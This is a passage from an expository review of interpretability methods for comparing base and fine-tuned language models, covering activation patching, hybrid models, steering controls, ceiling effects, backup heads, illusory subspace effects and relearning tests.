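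This doesn't show that the circles are irrelevant. The number of months to add explained 64% of the variance in the differences between the two models, so the other directions also carry information about the question. The circles may be an incomplete description of how the model represents that number, and the base readout may need both the circles and the other directions. Copying the base model's circles into the tuned model would test whether the tuned model needs its tidier circles.

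Todd and colleagues chose the difference directions on the same questions they used for the test, which may make the result look stronger than it is. A stricter test would find the directions on half of the questions and patch them on the other half. But the failure of the circles doesn't depend on this choice. The researchers saw the same failure on a second task, in which the model learns to break lines at a fixed width. Copying the expected three-dimensional feature lowered the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, although the two tuned models had reached 4.6 and 7.3.

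### Large changes and important components

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared how much each layer's attention patterns had changed with how much the layer's connections mattered to the task.

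To estimate each connection's importance, the researchers masked the relevant words in each prompt, such as sentiment words, and multiplied the resulting change in the connection's activation by the gradient of the task score. If masking changes an activation by 0.5 and the score rises by 4 for each unit of that activation, the connection gets an importance of 2. Because this estimate is a linear approximation, they checked it with actual patching. Corrupting the selected connections hurt performance far more than corrupting the same number of random ones.

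The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li, Sen and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

However, their two methods measure different things. The importance score compares normal and masked prompts within the tuned model, so it identifies the components that the task needs, including those that worked the same way before tuning. For example, a layer that detects sentiment words may be essential to the task even if tuning did not change it. To find out which changes matter, they would have to swap each layer's activations or weights between the base and tuned models. Their result is still a good reason not to infer a change's importance from its size.

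### How swaps go wrong

A hybrid can receive a state that neither original model would produce. Each half may be normal on its own while the combination is not, just as a height of 180 cm and a weight of 12 kg are both common but not in the same person. For steering, Laubrock recorded how many shifted states stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the observed values along the steering direction, which detects extreme values but not unusual combinations.

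A second warning sign is that the hybrid stops doing the task. The Apertus hybrid with 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base layers scored lower than either original model. It placed 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one, so its low score may partly reflect general disruption.

Laubrock used factual statements as a control. On these, only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the original models, compared with 10 of 36 on the textbook summaries. But the models were far better at the factual statements, so a better control, as he notes, would be a judgment on which they perform near chance and which fine-tuning did not affect.

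Results outside the original range also distort percentages. Researchers often report the share of a change that a patch transfers,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. One patch into the base model at layer 12 gave −0.48, which is 194% of the change from fine-tuning. With the question placed before the text, $d'$ was 0.36 before fine-tuning and −0.19 after it, and exchanging only the question states raised the base model to 0.55, a share of −35%. A share above 100% or below 0 can't be a portion of the change. It shows that the parts interact or that the hybrid has an effect of its own. Shares are also unstable when the original models barely differ, because the denominator is then close to 0. They should always be reported with the raw scores and their uncertainty.

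Ceiling effects can hide real changes. Laubrock's $d'$ cannot exceed 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements or 4.54 with 748, because the formula has to cap the score for a perfect ranking. If a patch reduces the separation between true and false statements but leaves every pair in the right order, the score stays the same. In his test of transferred probes at the text positions, 89% of the values for the textbook summaries and 67% for the newspaper segments were at the maximum. The best remedy is to use harder items. Measuring the gap between the classes also helps, because this measure keeps growing after the ranking is perfect.

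Backup pathways can make an important component look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that do little until a researcher disables another head, then take over part of that head's work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a component that contributes 10 units would seem to contribute 3. If a single patch has little effect, patching the suspected component and its likely backups together can show their combined effect.

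Patching a subspace can create the opposite error, an effect that is absent from the network's normal computation. Todd and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2023) about illusory effects of patching, and a published reply by Wu and colleagues. Suppose, for example, that the state is (3, 0) in the donor and (0, 0) in the recipient, and the readout weights are (0, 2). The readout doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is 0 in both runs, so copying the whole state doesn't change the output. But if a researcher copies only the part along the direction (1, 1), the recipient's state becomes (1.5, 1.5) and its output rises by 3.

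The patch changed a coordinate that stays constant across the prompts. The direction's correlation with the feature and its effect on the output come from different coordinates, although together they make it look like a good candidate. Comparing the subspace patch with a patch of the full state reveals the problem in this case. If the subspace patch has an effect that the full patch lacks, that effect may be an artefact, although another part of the state could also be cancelling a real effect.

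### Choosing control directions

The usual control for an intervention is a random direction or subspace of the same size, but this can be too weak a test. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random 64-dimensional subspace contains on average only 1.6% of the squared difference between two models. Todd and colleagues' random subspaces raised accuracy to 37.2% at most, about what one would expect from copying so little. The comparison shows that not just any 64 directions would work, but it doesn't show that the chosen directions matter more than others along which the models differ equally.

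Laubrock's steering controls were stricter. He drew 50 random directions from the space spanned by the top 20 principal components of the activations, so that each followed variation actually present in them. He made another 50 by randomly splitting the texts of each class in half and subtracting one half's average activation from the other's. A feature direction passed only if its effect was large compared with those of all 100 controls.

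The control steps also have to match the feature step in size, either in length or in standard deviations. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 5 along the feature and 0.5 along a control direction. A step of length 10 is then 2 standard deviations along the feature but 20 along the control, which takes the activations far outside their normal range. A step of 2 standard deviations along the control has a length of only 1 and may be too small to do anything. Laubrock matched the controls both ways. As a positive control, he also steered along the direction in which the model's own answers vary. If that had no effect, a null result for the feature would show only that the method doesn't work at that layer.

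### What fast relearning can show

Some researchers retrain a fine-tuned network on its old task and treat fast recovery as a sign that the old feature survived. This is reasonable because a network that still encodes the feature only has to rebuild its readout. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned networks usually recovered their old skill faster than a network without that skill could learn it.

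But a network can also relearn quickly for other reasons. It may rebuild the skill from related features, such as general knowledge of language, that neither round of training changed. The task may be easy, or the learning rate high. The network may also learn the answers directly from the examples, in which case even a network that never had the skill would improve quickly. The experiment therefore needs a comparison network that never had the skill but otherwise matches the tuned one. Slow recovery doesn't establish erasure either, since a new readout takes longer to learn from a feature that has become small.

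Testing on material that is absent from the retraining data would give stronger evidence. Suppose a tuned model fails questions about 1,000 unrelated facts that its base model answered correctly. A researcher could retrain it on 100 of those facts and test it on the other 900. If it then answers many of the 900 correctly, the retraining examples can't have supplied those facts, so the model must have retained the information in some form. Freezing the layers below a cut during retraining would show whether a new readout could use the representation at that cut. Neither result would identify why the tuned model failed before, because retraining replaces the readout in question. Identifying the cause requires swaps and interventions on the tuned model before it is retrained.
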